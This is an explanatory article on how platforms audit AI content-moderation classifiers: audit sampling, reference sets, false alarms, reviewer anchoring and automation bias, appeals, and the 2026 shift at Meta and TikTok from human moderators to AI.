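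The team can't use the same audit items for both training and testing. Suppose it adds the three misses from the million-item audit to the training set, with the correct labels, and the next classifier learns to catch them. On the old audit, the new classifier appears to have 100% recall. But those three items represented about 990 misses, and the team doesn't know whether the classifier catches the rest.

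Keeping missed audit items out of the training set isn't always enough to keep them useful for measuring recall. If the classifier missed a threat about flowers, moderators will probably search for the phrase and add other examples to the training set. That is the right way to correct the error, but the old audit item then tests a pattern that the team has taught the classifier. Only a new random sample can show whether overall recall has improved. A team that wants to train on some audit items should randomly split the sample between training and auditing before anyone sees the labels, keeping near-duplicates in the same group.

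### Frozen and refreshed reference sets

A reference set lets a team compare classifiers without paying for new human labels each time. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's reference set, which was labelled by subject experts. Each release is frozen, and later releases add new items. If the same model scores differently on the same release, either the software has changed or the model is giving inconsistent answers. If its scores fall on the newest items, the content has probably changed in ways the model can't handle.

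To choose new items, Tian and colleagues train a model to recognise material already in the reference set and favour candidates that look different. This adds variety with little effort, but it can miss posts that look ordinary and have a new meaning. For example, "Time to send the councillor flowers" would resemble many posts about real bouquets, even if "flowers" had taken on a new meaning. Some additions should therefore come from random audits, and Pinterest includes its prevalence samples among the candidates.

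A reference set rich in harmful items can't show how the classifier will perform on real traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. Its precision is about 98% on a set in which half the posts are harmful, but only 31% on traffic in which 1% are.

When Pinterest changes a policy, experts relabel the existing set and keep the old labels beside the new ones. Comparing the two shows which labels changed before anyone modifies a classifier or a prompt. From then on, the team scores every model against the new labels only.

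Frozen sets also become less reliable with repeated use. If a team tests 20 candidates on 500 items, each with a true accuracy of 90%, the best will score about 92.5% on average if their errors are independent. Reporting that score would overstate the winner's accuracy by 2.5 points. Engineers at Pinterest repeatedly revise prompts against the expert set, which can produce the same effect. A team can guard against this by holding back some items until it has chosen a candidate, then replacing those items after using them.

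### When an audit should trigger a change

Small audits can suggest that recall has fallen when it hasn't, or miss a real drop. If recall stayed at 89% in the million-item example, about one monthly audit in 12 would still find at least six misses instead of the expected three. If recall fell to 80%, about one audit in seven would find three or fewer misses. Pooling a year of audits, with 36 misses among 36,000 checks, would narrow the estimated range for recall to about 85% to 92%, but only if the classifier and the traffic stayed the same.

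Checking many groups makes a false alarm more likely. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, gives an example in which each of 20 independent tests has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. Repeated checks over time cause a similar problem. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many model labels and raises an alarm only when even a cautious estimate of the error exceeds the tolerated level. Its limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the team checks.

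Appeals and user reports can reveal a problem between audits. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when a platform reverses a removal on appeal, using the original evidence and the same policy, it has judged that removal wrong. If a platform aims for at most 3% wrongful removals and reverses 47,000 of a million removals, it has missed the target unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. Low participation in appeals doesn't weaken this conclusion, because any wrongful removals that weren't appealed would only add to the total.

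Confirmed reports likewise give a minimum number of misses. If users had reported 600 of the missed items in the million-item example, recall could be at most about 93%, down from the 98% limit based on the audit alone. But a low number of reports or reversals doesn't show that a classifier is working well, since users may not notice the harm and the platform can grant fewer appeals.

A team should rule out a measurement error before changing the classifier. Pinterest's system alerts a member of staff when prevalence shifts by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect, which was between 5% and 6.5% of the usual level in three policy areas. Staff then label the same sample again and ask experts to check the posts that most affect the result.

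Relabelling makes sense when the errors fall in a kind of post that a team can find in its training data. Markov and colleagues, like the Qwen3Guard team, trained a model on each half of the data and used it to check the other half, flagging items whose labels differed from its predictions. If more than 30% of a random sample of the flagged items proved to be mislabelled, people relabelled all of them. At exactly 30%, people review between three and four items for each label they correct. This check can miss mistakes that occur in both halves, so a team also needs to audit unflagged items.

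It is reasonable to return to the earlier model when the new one does worse on the same fresh audit items. Suppose the two disagree on 42 items from a simple random sample, and the new one is wrong on 30 of them. Equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. After switching back, the team should also find and remove any training labels that the withdrawn model assigned, or its mistakes will still reach the next model. Pinterest stores the model, prompt and policy version with each daily run, and similar records for training labels would let a team find the ones to remove.

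Reverting to an earlier classifier doesn't help if it makes the same mistake. If audits find the error throughout the lineage, or nobody can tell which labels came from which model, the team should train a new classifier on a partly random sample that people have labeled under the current policy. It also has to raise the share of human labels in later rounds. If the share stays as small as before, the bias would start lower but climb towards the same limit, *d*/*h*.

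## How independent human reviewers are of the classifier

Increasing the share of training labels that come from people limits a classifier's bias only if those people correct its mistakes. Suppose a classifier marks "Time to send the councillor flowers" as acceptable, and a moderator clicks "confirm" without reading the rest of the conversation, which might show that the message is a threat. The training data gains a human label that adds no information to the classifier's verdict. That label is recorded in the same way as one from a moderator who read the whole conversation.

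Putting a person in the process therefore doesn't break the loop on its own. A human label is independent of the classifier to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- The classifier was not the only thing that determined which item the reviewer saw.
- The reviewer judged the item before seeing the classifier's verdict.
- Nobody rewrote the guidelines to match the classifier's output.
- The reviewer can overrule the classifier, and the correction reaches the training data.

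Random audit samples are chosen independently of the classifier, but review queues often aren't. Meta said in its integrity report for early 2025, quoted in Madhyamam Online's *Meta may replace human risk reviewers with AI for faster product rollouts*, that AI takes posts out of review queues when it is "highly confident" that they break no rule. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations but keeps them from seeing the violations that the AI most confidently misses.

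The condition on guidelines is easier to break by accident. In OpenAI's procedure for labelling with GPT-4, experts clarify the policy when their labels differ from the model's and the wording turns out to be ambiguous. This is useful, but a team could also narrow its definition of a threat to messages that mention a weapon or an injury, because the classifier handles those well. Reviewers following the new definition would pass the message about flowers, and agreement would rise even though the classifier had not improved. People can also move towards a model's categories unintentionally. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), analysts who saw a language model's list of topics for a set of texts produced different lists from analysts who worked without it.

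### Seeing the model's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on older automated systems found that people both followed bad advice and overlooked problems the system had failed to flag. In moderation, reviewers who made these errors would confirm the classifier's false alarms and its misses.

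*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines, using 20 possible themes. Five workers labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, either as text or already highlighted. The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggestions the workers also chose.

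| Annotators who had to choose a theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators found the suggestions about equally useful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The theme of basing decisions on data went from 4 excerpts to 19.

The effect on evaluation was just as large. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Neither model had changed, so a team that builds its reference set by having people review model labels could report a large improvement that comes only from the reviewing.

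This experiment can't show how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong. The themes were open to interpretation, unaided annotators often disagreed, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with definite answers. They asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

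Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after flagging an error. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of success was a person's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much. A moderation tool that requires a written reason for overruling the classifier, but none for agreeing with it, gives reviewers the same incentive to agree.

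Anchoring also changes the kind of error in the data. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which annotators who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors, which retraining preserves, while those who worked without machine labels made more random ones. Annotators who have all seen the same suggestion will also agree more often even when it is wrong, so agreement between them is no safeguard against these systematic errors.

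The earlier formula for bias can take anchoring into account. Let *a* be the share of needed corrections that reviewers fail to make because they saw the classifier's verdict. Then:

effective human share = *h* × (1 − *a*)

In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the majority of annotators working unaided rejected 60% of GPT-4's suggestions, while the majority of those who saw the suggestions rejected 13% to 19%, a drop of about three-quarters. If moderators' corrections fell by the same proportion, a human share of 0.5 would have the effect of a share of 0.125. With one point of bias added per generation, the total bias would level off at 8 points instead of 2.

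Moderators may well resist a classifier's wrong suggestions better than some studies of automation bias suggest. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions, and they were more accurate with suggestions than without. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it had all tested experts on work like their own, while many of the other nine had paid crowd workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Trained moderators are closer to the experts, but those with only a few seconds per post may behave more like the crowd workers.

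A team can measure anchoring in its own queue by hiding the classifier's verdict on a random part of it. Suppose reviewers disagree with 6% of "acceptable" verdicts when the verdicts are hidden and 2% when they are shown. If the blind reviewers are right, seeing the verdict makes reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors they would otherwise catch, so *a* is two-thirds. Hiding the verdict may not slow reviewers down. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although those with suggestions also had to rate them.

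Reviewers who don't see the classifier's verdict can still be biased. *Power Echoes* (2026) had 50 people moderate conflicts between a stronger and a weaker party, with or without suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Those working alone showed five biases in favour of the stronger party, and these biases persisted among those given suggestions. If a classifier has learned from people with the same biases, independent reviewers may make the same mistakes it does.

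### Annotators who consult a language model themselves

Even when a platform hides its classifier's output from annotators, their labels can still come from a model, because they can ask a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they had hired to summarise medical abstracts used a language model. In a later experiment, their group estimated the share at about 30% when workers received no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share roughly in half.

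Those figures are several years old and come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" takes one click, so annotators have less reason to delegate it. They are probably most tempted to do so for posts in unfamiliar slang or another language, where a platform also most needs a human opinion.

Undisclosed chatbot use makes the human share of labels, *h*, look higher than it is. If people supply half of a platform's labels but copy a fifth of them from a chatbot, *h* is 0.4, not 0.5. The copied labels may still correct some of the classifier's mistakes if the chatbot comes from another developer, but models from different developers share many errors. Asking annotators what tools they use, without penalising honest answers, would at least let a team separate copied labels from human ones. A team that forbids all help should also give annotators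 another way to look up unfamiliar phrases.

### When reviewers disagree about what an error is

Even when they work blind, moderators often disagree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) summarises two earlier studies in which moderators judged comments from large Reddit forums. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. The moderators' judgements differed from what had happened to the comments on Reddit in 26% and 28% of cases.

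Disagreement between moderators limits how precisely anyone can measure a classifier's errors. If every comment has a right answer and each moderator is wrong independently at a rate *e*, two moderators will disagree on a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of comments. A disagreement rate of 23% would then imply that each moderator is wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect classifier would match one moderator's labels only about 87% of the time, and the majority label of three moderators about 95% of the time.

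The assumption that each item has a right answer often fails. One moderator may read a policy on insults as protecting politicians while another doesn't, and a vote then records which reading is more common on the team. Training can also change how reviewers read a policy. Instagram's prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity, the estimated share of views that go to such content, rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how people review the samples. An unchanged classifier scored against both sets of labels could have appeared to miss far more content on the later set.

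Getting several opinions on every post takes more work, so Koshy and colleagues built a tool that predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends a panel when it expects disagreement. On a large set of toxic comments, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, where crowd workers applied a real Reddit rule, 60% of cases had to go to panels to get the same result. In one version of the design, panel members can't see earlier votes until they have cast their own, which prevents them from anchoring on their colleagues' votes. However, the tool still influences which posts get a second opinion, so a post stays with one moderator if the tool wrongly expects agreement.

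Expert adjudication, in which a specialist settles a disputed label, helps most when settling the dispute requires specialist knowledge. Someone who knows the forum can explain what "flowers" means there, and a policy specialist can point out an exemption that a reviewer forgot. If two experts disagree after reading the same evidence, the policy is probably unclear. The team then has to decide what the rule should be, write it down and relabel similar posts. Until then, it can record the split as a probability so that the successor isn't trained to treat either label as certain. Experts need the same protection from anchoring as other reviewers, and they should also see some posts that nobody disputed.

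### Appeals as a source of labels

User appeals come from outside the classifier and produce human labels on posts it may have got wrong. Meta trained the language models that moderate its platforms partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

As at TikTok, appeals correct mostly false alarms, so training only on appeal decisions could make a successor more lenient.

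The corrections also depend on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 5% of the others, the platform will receive 650 appeals. Reviewers who decide every appeal correctly will reverse 200 removals. That is 31% of appeals but only 2% of removals, while the true error rate is 10%. If speakers of one language appeal wrongful removals six times as often as speakers of another, they will produce six times as many corrections, even when the classifier wrongly removes the same number of posts from each group.

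A reversal isn't always evidence of a mistake, either, since Meta also restores posts "when circumstances change", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. A rejected appeal is even weaker evidence that the removal was correct, because the reviewer knows the platform removed the post. Mixing appealed posts into the ordinary queue, unmarked, would let reviewers judge them without knowing this.

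Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions for at least six months, though small companies are generally exempt. Platforms may not decide these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. But Article 20 doesn't require those staff to judge a post before seeing the classifier's verdict.

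People who reported a post can also use this procedure to challenge the platform's decision to leave it up, so complaints can uncover some misses. They will uncover a coded threat only if someone understands it, reports it and then challenges the decision.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal errors that an average hides. But the Act doesn't specify how to calculate the indicators, and Wei and colleagues proposed their stratified samples partly to fill that gap. A reversal rate would be a poor substitute for an error rate, as the example of 10,000 removals shows.

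Meta's worldwide figures for enforcement precision are more useful than a reversal rate. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Social Media Today quotes Meta's definition of precision, which is the usual one, the share of removals that were correct. About one removal in 11 on Facebook was therefore wrong by Meta's own standard. Precision doesn't account for violating posts that Meta failed to remove.

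### Meta and TikTok in 2026

Both companies have been cutting the staff who could provide independent checks. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to other work. The company-wide cuts included integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platforms, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Meta is also reducing its use of outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied moderators.

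Unnamed employees described the results to the Guardian in November. One, quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026), spoke of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) adds that an employee had several times tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the team no longer existed. Employees also said that mistakes can now spread faster and are harder to get corrected. If so, Meta's reviewers have lost some of their ability to overrule the system. But the Guardian's report doesn't trace any particular takedown to an AI error, and Meta says that people can still appeal.

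An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Others told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta denies this and says it will switch to AI only where the technology has consistently beaten existing systems in all its tests.

Meta's main evidence is still its claim of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. Suppose human reviewers remove 900 harmful posts and 100 acceptable ones. On the simplest reading of the claim, the AI would remove 990 harmful posts and 87 acceptable ones, improving precision from 90% to about 92%. But if there were 3,000 harmful posts in all, recall would rise only from 30% to 33%. The two percentages alone can't show how many violations both people and the AI miss.

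Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each system with the company's "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. If the same reviewers supplied the answers behind the 13% figure, a mistake means a verdict they disagreed with. That would be a sensible standard, but Meta hasn't said whether it used this standard for the figure, how it chose the test posts, how many experts judged each one, or whether they saw the AI's verdict first. In the example, the error rate among removals falls from 10% to about 8%. Anchoring far weaker than Schroeder and colleagues measured could produce a gap of that size.

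The average may also combine very different results. In March, Meta reported that AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the gain was that large in one area but only 13% overall, it may have been small or negative in others. Results by language and policy would show whether the employees' complaints about languages other than English are justified.

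Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits language models with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The fall may be real, but if related models now both remove the content and help measure what is left, they could miss the same violations at both steps, making the reported figure too low. Having people check part of the sample without seeing the models' decisions would settle this, and Meta may already do so. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* describes potential benefits of the change, including better moderation in languages with little training data, but calls for more data, published assessments and independent oversight.

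TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that dismissed workers are fighting the decision. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and automated detection found over 97% of them. That percentage doesn't measure the error rate, the number of harmful videos left up, or the share of training labels that people assigned.

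Staff cuts alone don't show that either company trains new classifiers on unchecked classifier decisions. Chen and colleagues provide separate evidence for TikTok, describing smaller classifiers that learn from a large model's confident labels without a person reviewing each one. The reports on Meta show only that its models learned from past human decisions, not where the labels for its next models will come from as people make fewer of those decisions.
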